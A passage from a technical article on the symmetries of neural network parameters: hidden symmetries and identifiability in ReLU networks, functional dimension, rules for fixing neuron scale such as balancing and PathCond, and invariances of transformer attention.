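3. **Exclude exceptional settings.** The exceptional settings have lower dimension than the whole parameter space, so the functions they compute also form a set of lower dimension. Some open set of the remaining settings shares no function with them.

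The third step is necessary because exceptional settings can disguise which layer a crease comes from. Grillo and Montúfar give the example of a function with three creases that meet at (1, 0). Two ways to compute it are

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 2·ReLU(x₂) − 1) − ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)

−ReLU(ReLU(x₂ + 1) − ReLU(2x₂ − x₁ + 1) − 1)

In the first formula, the visible crease along x₂ = 0 comes from the first layer. In the second formula, that crease comes from the second layer, and the one along x₁ = 2x₂ + 1 comes from the first. In a third parameter setting, the remaining crease comes from the first layer.

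The question is still open for architectures with a hidden layer of width one. Every neuron after that layer depends on a single number, so the creases of these neurons cannot cross in the way the proof requires. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of these architectures have no identifiable parameter settings, although they call this somewhat speculative.

### Counting the dimensions of the function space

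We can also use identifiable settings to find a network's effective number of parameters. For a finite list of inputs, the Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which the network's outputs change as each parameter changes. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes can move the outputs. The functional dimension at a setting is the largest rank over all finite lists of inputs, and the functional dimension of an architecture is the largest such value over all settings.

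Each hidden neuron's weights can be rescaled along one direction without changing any output, so the functional dimension is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. On an open set of identifiable parameter settings, rescaling is the only continuous change that keeps the function fixed, so the functional dimension equals this bound. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem therefore determines the functional dimension of every architecture it covers.

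Consider a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

- Weights: 2·3 + 3·1 = 9
- Biases: 3 + 1 = 4
- Parameters: 9 + 4 = 13
- Functional dimension: 13 − 3 = 10

We can check this count directly. Each hidden neuron contributes a crease, which takes two numbers to describe, and a change of slope across it, which takes one. The three hidden neurons therefore take nine numbers, and the output bias is the tenth. In general, each hidden neuron has one bias, so subtracting the number of hidden neurons from the number of parameters leaves the number of weights plus the number of output biases.

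In a large network, rescaling removes only a small fraction of the dimensions. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 neurons and 10 outputs has 669,706 parameters and a functional dimension of 668,682.

The functional dimension is lower at parameter settings with a continuous hidden symmetry. The network with the masked crease has 11 parameters and three hidden neurons, so its functional dimension is at most 8. But the masked crease can also shift without changing the function, so the dimension is only 7. If we change the second-layer bias from −1 to 1, both first-layer creases become visible and the dimension rises to 8.

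In *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick used functional dimension to estimate how common hidden symmetries are in randomly initialized networks. Their experiments suggest that the probability that a network has no hidden symmetries falls towards zero as depth increases, and rises towards one as width and input dimension increase together.

### Why an open set is not enough

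Settings with hidden symmetries can fill an open set, just as identifiable settings can. For example, a neuron in the second hidden layer with clearly negative incoming weights and bias stays off under any small change to the parameters. So finding an open set of identifiable settings does not show that almost all settings are identifiable. How much of the parameter space each kind takes up is unknown for most architectures.

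One might hope that hidden symmetries at least always indicate a wasted neuron, as they do in tanh networks with one hidden layer. Grillo and Montúfar prove that they do not. Their counterexamples use two neurons in the last hidden layer that are always on. If p and q are the outputs of these neurons, and a neuron in the next layer gives them weights u and v, then

u·p + v·q = u·(p + 0.1q) + (v − 0.1u)·q

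Two neurons in the same layer may always be on, with positive outputs p and q that a neuron in the next layer combines as u·p + v·q. The first neuron can compute p + 0.1q instead of p, because this is also positive and linear in the layer's inputs. Changing v to v − 0.1u then keeps the combined contribution the same. The same change works for every neuron in the next layer, with its own u and v. If there are at least two outputs, the pair can contribute two independent linear functions, which a single always-on neuron cannot replace.

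The theorem applies to networks with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer (including the input and output), and at least four in the last hidden layer. Each such architecture has an open set of parameter settings that can be varied continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the network's function, even though no network with fewer neurons in some layers can compute that function. It also has an open set of identifiable settings.

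Two always-on neurons can mix by any invertible 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity, which gives four dimensions of freedom. Two of these are ordinary rescalings, but each neuron's bias can also shift, so there are four hidden dimensions in total. More generally, Gegenfurtner and colleagues find k² hidden dimensions for k always-on neurons, if k is smaller than both the number of inputs and the number of outputs of that part of the network.

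### A complete description for two hidden layers

Gegenfurtner and colleagues study what they call three-layer bottleneck networks. These have three layers of weights, and so two hidden layers, the first of which is no wider than the input. For a generic parameter setting of such a network, they describe all the generic settings that give the same function.

The bottleneck simplifies the problem because the first layer can then produce every combination of positive outputs. Whether a second-layer neuron ever switches, and whether it masks a crease, therefore depends only on the signs of its incoming weights and its bias. If the first hidden layer has at least two neurons, a generic setting fails to be identifiable exactly if at least one of these sign patterns occurs:

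| Signs in the second layer | Effect | Hidden freedom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias | It is always off | Its weights and bias can vary |
| Some neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias | It is always on | Its bias can shift, and it can mix with other always-on neurons |
| Every neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and all other weights and biases are negative | The layer masks that neuron's crease | The crease can shift |

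If there is no masked crease and no neuron that is always off, the first layer is the same in all generic equivalents, up to reordering and rescaling, so any remaining freedom is in the second layer. Besides mixing, always-on neurons sometimes allow other neurons to be reversed, by absorbing the linear term in ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. No reversal is possible if there are fewer always-on neurons than first-layer neurons and also fewer than outputs.

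If there is a masked crease, what it can do depends on the width of the second layer. With at least two second-layer neurons, the crease can shift but not turn. Each second-layer neuron has a visible piece of crease parallel to the masked one, and two parallel pieces are enough to fix the direction. With only one second-layer neuron, there is also a finite set of reversals. In the numerical example, we can reverse the second neuron and compensate in the first:

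ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1)

This is the same function as before. At (3, −1), for example, the original gives 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 and the new version gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The masked crease now runs diagonally. If the first layer has n₁ neurons, each of the other n₁ − 1 can be reversed or not, so there are 2^(n₁ − 1) versions, each with its own range of shifts.

Since only signs matter, it is possible to estimate the share of identifiable settings among weights drawn uniformly from a ball around zero. With n₁ and n₂ neurons in the two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove the bounds

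1 − n₂/2^(n₁) − n₁/2^(n₁n₂) ≤ share ≤ (1 − 1/2^(n₁+1))^(n₂)

| Hidden widths n₁ and n₂ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 3 | 62% | 82% |
| 10 and 10 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 10 and 1,000 | 2% | 61% |

A wide first layer makes it unlikely that all the signs of a given second-layer neuron agree, but a very wide second layer has many neurons where this could happen. The bounds apply to random weights, and training may well change how often these sign patterns occur.

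### Why checking pairs of layers is not enough

With three hidden layers, a hidden symmetry can depend on all of them at once. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which each pair of consecutive hidden layers is identifiable by itself but the whole network is not. One neuron per layer is enough to show the mechanism:

h = ReLU(x), y = ReLU(1 − h), z = ReLU(5 − y)

In the full network, the first neuron cuts off negative values of h, so y lies between 0 and 1 and 5 − y is always positive. The third neuron is therefore always on, and a change in its bias can be offset by a change in the next layer's bias. If we consider only the last two neurons, h can be any number. At h = −10, y is 11 and the third neuron is off, so its crease is visible and its bias is no longer free to change. In the actual construction the layers are wider, and generic weights make both pairs identifiable.

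For networks with polynomial activations, such as z³, either all generic parameter settings of an architecture are identifiable or none are, according to Grillo and Montúfar. A high enough degree guarantees identifiability, up to reordering and rescaling. Usevich and co-authors (2025) also showed that examining pairs of consecutive layers can be enough to establish identifiability in deep polynomial networks. ReLU networks are less uniform, and can have large regions of parameter space in which some neurons never switch between active and inactive, whereas a polynomial network has one formula for all inputs.

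### Testing whether two networks are equivalent

For generic bottleneck networks with two hidden layers, the complete description gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two parameter settings compute the same function. The algorithm first removes the second-layer neurons that are always off and uses the signs to check for a masked crease.

If there is none, the algorithm checks whether the first layers are the same up to order and positive scale. It then compares the creases of the second layer, the changes of slope across them, and the linear formula in one region. If both networks mask a crease, the algorithm matches all the other first-layer creases and solves for the single shift t that would turn one network into the other. With only one second-layer neuron, the algorithm can determine the right combination of reversals from the orientations of the matched neurons, which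 avoids searching through what could be exponentially many combinations.

Without the bottleneck condition, testing equivalence is coNP-hard, so an algorithm that is fast in every case would imply P = NP. The proof uses earlier work by Froese and co-authors (2026), who encode a graph problem in a small ReLU network. The network's maximum is higher when the graph contains a certain group of mutually connected points. Adding a ReLU neuron with a threshold between the two possible maxima makes the final output zero everywhere exactly when there is no such group. Testing whether this network is equivalent to one that always outputs zero therefore solves the graph problem.

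The bottleneck condition by itself does not make the test easy either. Adding enough inputs that the network ignores makes any first layer narrower than the input, and the problem stays hard. The resulting networks are not generic, because many of their weights are exactly zero. It is unknown whether generic weights would make the test easy when the first layer is wide. Gegenfurtner and colleagues expect it to remain hard, but they have no efficient way to turn the hard examples into generic ones.

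These results also imply that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can compute a normal form for every ReLU network with two hidden layers, although one exists for tanh networks with a single hidden layer. Such an algorithm would make it easy to test whether two networks are equivalent.

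## How should the scale of each ReLU neuron be fixed?

Positive rescaling alone is much easier to handle than the whole fibre. A rule for fixing the scale selects one point on each rescaling orbit, without accounting for the order of the neurons or any hidden symmetries. Several such rules exist, and which one is used can affect how well training works.

### Rules for a single neuron

The neuron 2·ReLU(3x − 6) has the rescaling orbit (w, b, a) = (3s, −6s, 2/s). The simplest rule sets the norm of the incoming weights to 1. Here that means s = 1/3, which selects (1, −2, 6). In *Understanding symmetries in deep networks*, Badrinarayanan, Mishra and Cipolla (2015) kept the filters of an image network at norm 1 throughout training. On a dataset of handwritten digits, this gave better test performance than batch normalization.

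Another rule balances the neuron by making its incoming and outgoing norms equal. Rescaling turns these norms into s·in and out/s, so

s·in = out/s, which gives s = √(out/in)

For the example, s = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816.

Choosing the point on the orbit with the smallest total norm gives the same rule. *A Theory of Synaptic Neural Balance* (Baldi, Alexos and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation. Let A be the sum of the squared incoming weights and B the sum of the squared outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by s and dividing the outgoing weights by s makes the total s²A + B/s². The product of these two positive terms is AB for every s, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives s⁴ = B/A, which is the balancing factor.

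All of this leaves open whether the bias counts as an incoming weight. If it does, the incoming norm of the example is √(3² + 6²) ≈ 6.71 instead of 3, and both rules select a different point:

| Rule | Factor s | Selected (w, b, a) | w² + a² | w² + b² + a² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting point) | 1 | (3, −6, 2) | 13 | 49 |
| Incoming norm 1, bias left out | 0.333 | (1, −2, 6) | 37 | 41 |
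| Incoming norm 1, bias counted | 0.149 | (0.45, −0.89, 13.42) | 180.2 | 181 |
| Balanced, bias left out | 0.816 | (2.45, −4.90, 2.45) | 12 | 36 |
| Balanced, bias counted | 0.546 | (1.64, −3.28, 3.66) | 16.1 | 26.8 |

Each balanced setting minimizes its own total, with or without the bias, and the literature uses both conventions. One reason to count the bias is weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared parameters. *PathProx* (2022) proves that any setting that minimizes the loss plus weight decay must be balanced, and if the penalty includes the biases, the balance must include them too. One reason to leave the bias out is that its size depends on where the input scale has its zero. If we measure the input from 2 instead of 0, the function becomes 2·ReLU(3x), the bias vanishes, and the two conventions agree.

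Balancing fails for a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, because the total norm keeps falling as s approaches zero and never reaches a minimum. The unit-norm rule still works in that case, but it fails if the incoming norm is zero.

### Deep networks

In a deep network, a weight between two hidden neurons is outgoing for one and incoming for the other, so balancing one neuron can unbalance its neighbours. Take the chain w₃·ReLU(w₂·ReLU(w₁x)) with weights 8, 1 and 1, and balance its two neurons in turn:

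| Step | w₁, w₂, w₃ | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 8, 1, 1 | 66 |
| Balance the first neuron | 2.83, 2.83, 1 | 17 |
| Balance the second | 2.83, 1.68, 1.68 | 13.66 |
| Balance the first again | 2.18, 2.18, 1.68 | 12.34 |
| Balance the second again | 2.18, 1.92, 1.92 | 12.09 |
| Limit | 2, 2, 2 | 12 |

The unit-norm rule needs only one pass from input to output, which gives 1, 1 and 8 and moves all the scale into the last layer.

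Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, turned repeated balancing into an algorithm for whole networks. Give each hidden neuron j a scale factor dⱼ, and set the factors of the inputs and outputs to 1. The algorithm minimizes

φ = Σ |wᵢⱼ · dⱼ/dᵢ|ᵖ

where the sum runs over all connections from a neuron i to a neuron j. With p = 2 this is the sum of squared weights. The algorithm goes through the hidden layers one by one and sets each neuron's factor to √(out/in), where both are p-norms that it computes with the current factors of the neighbouring layers. Neurons in the same layer share no weights, so it can update them all at once. Biases don't count towards φ, but the algorithm rescales them along with the incoming weights to preserve the function.

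Stock and colleagues proved that this converges to a unique set of factors, as long as every hidden neuron has a connection to an input and to an output. Uniqueness follows from substituting d = eᵘ, which turns each term of φ into a constant times e^(p(uⱼ − uᵢ)), a convex function of u. Since u is zero at the inputs and outputs, the differences along the connections determine every u in the network. This makes φ strictly convex, so it has at most one minimum. The result is a canonical representative of the rescaling orbit but not of the fibre, since two networks can also compute the same function in other ways, which Stock and colleagues explicitly set aside.

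Saul (2023), in *Weight-Balancing Fixes and Flows for Deep Learning*, minimizes a more general norm, which takes a p-norm within each row of the weight matrix and then a q-norm across the rows. Saul's method updates the factors of all hidden neurons in parallel, and the norm falls steadily to its global minimum. Baldi and colleagues remark that an earlier method, apparently this one, came with a proof of convergence but not of uniqueness. They prove that their own procedure, which balances neurons in random order, always ends at the same weights. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) uses Saul's algorithm to measure how balanced a network is, dividing the network's current norm by the smallest norm the algorithm can find.

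If balancing a deep network includes the biases, the balanced weights grow with depth. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) points out that the sum of squared weights in each layer then equals the sum of squared weights and biases in the previous layer. Without biases, the sum of squared weights is the same in every layer.

*Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network* (Lindsey and Menon, 2025) shows that balanced weights also minimize the sum of squares in linear layers. But there the minimum isn't a single point, because the symmetries of linear layers include rotations, which leave the sum of squares unchanged.

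Equi-normalization also works for convolutional layers, where each channel gets one factor, and for max-pooling, because scaling the inputs by a positive factor scales their maximum by the same factor. Skip connections are harder because, when a layer's input is added unchanged to its output, each channel must have the same scale before and after the layer. Stock and colleagues therefore used a version of the image network ResNet-18 in which the skip connections have their own weights. They report unsatisfactory results for the deeper ResNet-50.

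They also rebalanced networks after every training step. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ResNet-18 with a batch size of 64 reached 70.1% accuracy with rebalancing, 69.4% with batch normalization, and 68.6% with no rebalancing and only one normalization layer, at the end. At a batch size of 256, batch normalization was slightly better than rebalancing.

However, exact balance lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, from 88.9% without rebalancing to 87.0%. Making each outgoing norm 1.2 times the incoming norm instead gave 89.3%. Both rules select a unique representative, so uniqueness alone is no reason to expect good training.

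### Products along paths

Instead of choosing a scale, one can describe the network by quantities that don't depend on it. A path runs from an input, or from the bias of a neuron, along the connections to an output. The path-lifting Φ lists the product of the parameters along each path. The example neuron has two paths, so

Φ = (w·a, b·a) = (6, −12)

These are the two products that stay constant along its orbit. The factor s cancels in the same way in a network of any depth. A path through a hidden neuron contains exactly one of the neuron's incoming weights, which rescaling multiplies by s, and one of its outgoing weights, which rescaling divides by s. A path that starts at the neuron's bias contains the bias and one outgoing weight, so s cancels again. Other paths contain none of the neuron's parameters, so rescaling doesn't change them.

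As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output is linear in Φ. It is the sum, over all paths whose neurons are all on, of the path's product times its input (or times 1 if the path starts at a bias). Φ and the signs of the parameters together determine the function.

The drawback is the number of paths. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) count about 4 × 10¹² paths in a network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons and only two million parameters. ResNet-18 has about 2 × 10⁵³. Φ is too large to write out for such networks, but some sums over all its entries are easy to compute.

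### Choosing a scale for faster training

Lebeurrier and colleagues use the path-lifting to choose a scale from which gradient descent should work well. Their method, PathCond, starts from the observation that training changes Φ only indirectly, through the parameters. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of Φ with respect to the parameters. With very small steps, Φ moves in the direction

−P∇ℓ, where P = JJᵀ

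Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to Φ, and P is called the path kernel. If P were the identity matrix, training would follow steepest descent in Φ, which is the same for every representative. Rescaling leaves Φ and ∇ℓ unchanged but alters P, so we can look for the scale that brings P closest to a multiple of the identity.

For one neuron, P is a 2 × 2 matrix with eigenvalues a² and a² + w² + b². At (w, b, a) = (3, −6, 2) these are 4 and 49, so Φ moves about 12 times as readily in one direction as in the other. At (1, −2, 6) they are 36 and 41.

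PathCond measures the distance from the identity with the log-determinant divergence, the sum of λ − log λ − 1 over the eigenvalues λ. Each term is zero at λ = 1 and grows as λ moves away from 1 in either direction. The overall scale of P can be chosen freely, since multiplying P by a constant only changes the step size.

P has a row for every path, but G = JᵀJ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as P and only one row per parameter. If rescaling multiplies parameter i by dᵢ, it divides row i and column i of G by dᵢ. The sum of the eigenvalues depends only on the diagonal of G, and the determinant changes by a known factor. The diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ is the sum, over all paths through parameter i, of the squared product of the other parameters on the path. One backward pass through the network computes all of these entries.

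This leaves a problem with one variable u for each hidden neuron. PathCond minimizes

F(u) = p·log(Σ e^(cᵢ)·Gᵢᵢ) − Σ cᵢ

where p is now the number of parameters. For a parameter that enters a hidden neuron, cᵢ includes −u for that neuron, and for one that leaves a hidden neuron it includes +u. The neuron's incoming parameters are then multiplied by e^(u/2). F is convex, and minimizing it for one neuron at a time only requires solving a quadratic equation.

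For the example, the diagonal of G is 4 for w, 4 for b and 45 for a. With X = eᵘ,

F = 3·log(8/X + 45X) + log X

Setting the derivative to zero gives 180X² = 16, so X ≈ 0.298 and the incoming factor is √X ≈ 0.546. This factor gives the balanced setting when the bias is counted.

The formula for F is exact only if G has no zero eigenvalues. But Φ doesn't change along a rescaling orbit, so each hidden neuron with nonzero parameters gives G a zero eigenvalue. Lebeurrier and colleagues note that G is generally not of full rank and use the formula anyway. This makes a large difference in the one-neuron example, where the ratio of the two eigenvalues of P approaches 1 as the incoming weights shrink towards zero, so the original criterion has no minimum. (1, −2, 6) scores better on that criterion than PathCond's choice, where the eigenvalues are 13.4 and 26.8. One neuron is an extreme case, with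 fewer paths than parameters, but the example suggests treating PathCond as a heuristic and judging it by its experiments.

In these experiments, Lebeurrier and colleagues rescaled networks once, before training:

- **Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10.** PathCond reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs (passes through the training data). The gain was largest with three hidden layers and smaller in deeper networks. Equi-normalization gave no speed-up.
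- **A convolutional network on CIFAR-10.** Test accuracy reached 80%, against 77% both for ordinary training and for Equi-normalization.
- **Autoencoders for handwritten digits.** These networks compress an image and reconstruct it. PathCond ended with a lower training loss in every case, and helped more when the layers differed more in width.

The computation took between 22% and 103% of the time of one training epoch, which is little in a run of 100 epochs.

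The 80% result is below the 88.9% that Stock and colleagues reached with the same convolutional architecture and no rescaling, using a tuned learning rate, momentum and weight decay. PathCond's gain came at a small fixed learning rate and shrank at larger ones. In the convolutional network, the ten rounds of computation that Lebeurrier and colleagues used achieved only 20–30% of the total decrease in F, so training didn't start from the point that the rule selects.

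The fully connected networks use batch normalization after each hidden linear layer, and PathCond doesn't rescale the normalization parameters. Batch normalization cancels a factor on a neuron's incoming weights, so nothing compensates for the inverse factor on the outgoing weights. The rescaled network therefore generally computes a different function, and some of the speed-up could come from this change.

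All the experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent on fairly small networks. Lebeurrier and colleagues leave transformers and optimizers with adaptive step sizes, such as Adam, to future work. But they found a similar speed-up with GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, for which rescaling only approximately preserves the network's function.

### A penalty instead of a rule

The penalty that Terin adds to the loss only pulls neurons towards balance instead of moving them there directly. It has the form

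λ · average over neurons of (log in − log out)²

The penalty does not include the bias, and λ sets the penalty's strength. For the example neuron, the squared difference between the log norms is (log 3 − log 2)² ≈ 0.16. At (1, −2, 6), it is about 3.2. It is zero when the two norms are equal.

Terin tested the penalty on a network with 20 hidden neurons that learns a wavy curve from noisy points. The errors below are averages over several runs, with standard deviations:

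| Strength λ | Training error | Validation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.536 ± 0.002 | 0.517 ± 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 0.531 ± 0.003 | 0.516 ± 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 0.528 ± 0.006 | 0.522 ± 0.013 |
| 0.20 | 0.524 ± 0.008 | 0.542 ± 0.041 |
| 0.50 | 0.518 ± 0.008 | 0.63 ± 0.16 |

The improvement at 0.05 is well within the noise, while strong settings clearly do harm. The penalty made training more stable. At a learning rate of 0.02, ordinary training became unstable, but training with λ = 0.2 did not. However, the stable runs had a higher validation error, 0.568 compared with 0.521 for the unstable ones.

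Terin describes the penalty as acting only on the redundant scale. On each orbit, the penalty is smallest at a balanced setting, but gradient descent on the penalty doesn't stay on the orbit. Starting from (3, −6, 2), very small steps on the penalty alone keep w² + a² at 13 and the bias at −6, and end at about (2.55, −6, 2.55). This raises the slope of the function from 6 to 6.5 and moves its crease from 2 to about 2.35. In actual training the loss opposes such changes, which may partly explain why a strong penalty hurts. Directly balancing a neuron avoids the problem because it changes all the neuron's parameters together.

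### Moving along the orbit, or ignoring it

The thesis *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) explains why scale matters for gradient descent. Scaling a weight down makes its gradient larger, so the smallest weights can receive the largest updates. Suppose we rescale the neuron in the earlier training example, with input 4 and target 10, to (0.03, −0.06, 200). With a step size of 0.001, one step changes the incoming weight by −3.2, about a hundred times its own size, and the outgoing weight by only −0.00024. This step turns the neuron off at this input, so its gradient there becomes zero.

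Teleportation uses this sensitivity by moving the network to another point on its orbit before a gradient step, so that the step starts from a better place. One can teleport once before training, as PathCond does, or repeatedly, as equi-normalization does when applied after every step. In *Dynamic Rescaling for Training GNNs*, Mustafa and Burkholz rescale networks for graph data during training to balance them and to control how fast different layers learn.

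Teleportation needs either a limit on how far it moves the network along the orbit or a criterion other than the steepest gradient. For the example with input 4, the squared gradient is proportional to 68/s² + 36s², which grows without limit as s approaches zero or infinity, so the orbit has no steepest point. A gradient step from a very steep point also overshoots.

The opposite approach is to make the optimizer indifferent to scale. *Path-SGD* (2015) calls an optimizer rescaling invariant if two networks on the same orbit remain on a common orbit after any number of steps. Path-SGD achieves this by dividing each parameter's gradient by a sum over the paths through that parameter, which in the squared version is the same Gᵢᵢ that PathCond uses. We can check this on the example, again with input 4 and target 10:

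| | (3, −6, 2) | (1, −2, 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (32, 8, 24) | (96, 24, 8) |
| Gᵢᵢ | (4, 4, 45) | (36, 36, 5) |
| Gradient divided by Gᵢᵢ | (8, 2, 0.53) | (2.67, 0.67, 1.6) |
| Output after a step of size 0.01 | 11.29 | 11.29 |

Each incoming update in the second column is one third of the corresponding update in the first, and the outgoing update is three times as large. The two networks therefore still compute the same function after the step, whereas a step of ordinary gradient descent makes their functions differ. G-SGD (Meng et al., 2019) also avoids the choice of scale by updating scale-invariant quantities.

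With an invariant optimizer, it no longer matters which representative training starts from, but good training isn't guaranteed. Stock and colleagues tried Path-SGD on an autoencoder and left its results out of their comparison because it performed poorly. They used their own implementation, so this is only weak evidence against the method.

### Do the criteria agree?

The criteria agree on very small examples. For a linear network u·v·x with two weights, Lebeurrier and colleagues report that choosing by the smallest weight norm, the smallest gradient or any of three measures of the loss's curvature leads to the settings where u and v have the same magnitude. They add that the agreement breaks down in larger models.

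Balancing does not always minimize the gradient, even for a single neuron with a bias. In the example with input 4, the gradient is smallest at s ≈ 1.17, while balancing gives 0.816 or 0.546. These scales need not coincide because the gradient depends on the data, which balancing does not use.

A second neuron also separates PathCond from balancing. Add ReLU(x), with parameters (1, 0, 1), to 2·ReLU(3x − 6), and give the network no output bias. ReLU(x) is already balanced, and since the two neurons share no weights, balancing treats each of them separately. But the logarithm in F couples all the neurons of a network:

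| Neuron | Balancing factor, bias counted | PathCond factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2·ReLU(3x − 6) | 0.546 | 0.586 |
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 0.497 |

PathCond moves the second neuron to about (0.50, 0, 2.01), although it was balanced to begin with.

The choice of rule therefore depends on the purpose. For comparing or storing networks, the smallest norm is a good choice because it needs no data and gives a unique set of weights whenever every hidden neuron has a connection to an input and to an output. For faster training, there isn't yet enough evidence to prefer any one rule. Exact balance did worse than no rebalancing in one of Stock and colleagues' own tests, and nobody has shown that PathCond keeps its advantage when the learning rate is well tuned.

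## Which changes of weights leave a transformer's function unchanged?

Attention multiplies some of its weight matrices together with no activation function between them. Each attention head's weights can therefore be transformed continuously by a pair of invertible matrices without changing the transformer's function, whereas a ReLU neuron's weights can be transformed only by a single scale factor.

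A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, which has 768 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2 small. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

An attention head has four weight matrices. It multiplies a token's vector x, written as a row, by three of them to get a query xW_Q, a key xW_K and a value xW_V, each with 64 entries in GPT-2 small. The score from token m to token n is the dot product of m's query and n's key, up to a constant factor. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head averages the values with these weights. The fourth matrix, W_O, converts the average back to 768 entries. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each,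 and every layer adds up the outputs of its heads.

### Two matrices per head

The score can be written as

(x_m·W_Q)(x_n·W_K)ᵀ = x_m·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·x_nᵀ

so the query and key matrices matter only through the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix A, we can replace W_Q with W_Q·A and W_K with W_K·(A⁻¹)ᵀ, and A cancels in the product. With two entries instead of 64, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a score of 5. One possible A adds the second query entry to the first and subtracts the first key entry from the second. This gives the query (3, 2) and the key (3, −2), and the score is still 9 − 4 = 5.

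The value and output matrices have the same freedom. Averaging over tokens and multiplying by W_O can be done in either order, so only the product W_V·W_O affects the output. We can replace W_V with W_V·B and W_O with B⁻¹·W_O for any invertible B.

Reordering the heads within a layer also leaves the function unchanged, because the layer only adds up their outputs. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) compares a head to a neuron with an invertible matrix in place of its scale factor.

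A and B have 64² free entries each, so the attention heads of GPT-2 small have

12 · 12 · (64² + 64²) = 1,179,648

redundant dimensions. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, likewise report over 1.1 million for a transformer with 110 million parameters. That is about 1% of the model, or one twenty-fourth of its attention weights.

With one head of size 768 in each layer, half of the attention weights would be redundant. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) points out that with H heads of the usual size, the share is 1/(2H). Morrow suggests that this drop in redundancy may partly explain why models with several heads perform well. But splitting a head also changes which functions the layer can compute, so comparing performance alone cannot separate that effect from the effect of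 lower redundancy.

### Feed-forward neurons

The feed-forward part is an ordinary network with one hidden layer, so reordering its neurons along with their weights leaves its output unchanged. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of these neurons per layer. It uses GELU, so positive rescaling does not preserve the output exactly, and reordering is the only usual neuron symmetry that applies. Many recent models have gated feed-forward layers, which multiply each neuron's activation by a second, linear value. Scaling that value by any nonzero number and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the output unchanged.

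### Positions, shared keys and biases

GPT-2 encodes a token's position by adding a vector to its embedding, the vector that first represents the token. This changes what the heads receive but not how their matrices cancel. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which LLaMA and Qwen models use, acts inside the score. It splits the 64 entries of each query and key into 32 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score becomes

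x_m·W_Q·R·W_Kᵀ·x_nᵀ

where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. A now cancels only if it commutes with R at every distance.

Suppose we double the first query entry and halve the first key entry. If R does nothing, the query (1, 0) and the key (0, 1) have a score of 0 before and after this change. But if R turns the key by 90 degrees to (−1, 0), the score changes from −1 to −2.

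For each pair, the only changes that still leave the function unchanged are rotation and uniform scaling, which together amount to multiplying by a nonzero complex number. Each pair therefore contributes two dimensions, which gives a head 64 query-key dimensions instead of 4,096. The values are not rotated, so they keep all 4,096 of their dimensions. For 12 layers of 12 heads, the total falls to 599,040 dimensions.

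Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that no other change to the query and key weights leaves the function of generic RoPE attention unchanged. They conclude that RoPE attention represents a strictly larger class of functions than ordinary attention. The smaller symmetry group shows that the functions of RoPE attention form a set of higher dimension, but not that this set contains every function of ordinary attention.

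Some models save memory by having several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. All the heads in a group must then use the same A and B. For a model without RoPE that has 12 layers, each with 12 heads in four groups, 393,216 dimensions of symmetry remain.

Biases allow a few more changes that leave the function unchanged. A key bias adds the same amount to all of a given query's attention scores, which doesn't change the softmax output, so the 9,216 key biases in GPT-2 small have no effect. A value bias adds a constant vector to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to 1, and the output bias can absorb this vector. Query biases do affect the function, and A must multiply them too. With RoPE, key biases also matter, because the rotation makes their contribution depend on the distance between the tokens.

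### Rotating the residual stream

Another symmetry, rotation of the token vectors, involves all layers at once. Many transformers apply RMSNorm to a token's vector before each attention or feed-forward part. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. Rotation preserves the vector's length, so it commutes with the division, but it generally does not commute with multiplication by the learned scales. We can remove the scales by multiplying each row of the next weight matrices by the corresponding scale and then setting the scales to 1.

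We can also rotate or reflect the residual stream with any orthogonal 768 × 768 matrix O. We multiply everything that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings, by O, and multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Oᵀ on the other side, which undoes the change. The whole model must use the same O because the stream adds up contributions from different layers. These orthogonal matrices form a family with 768 · 767/2 = 294,528 dimensions.

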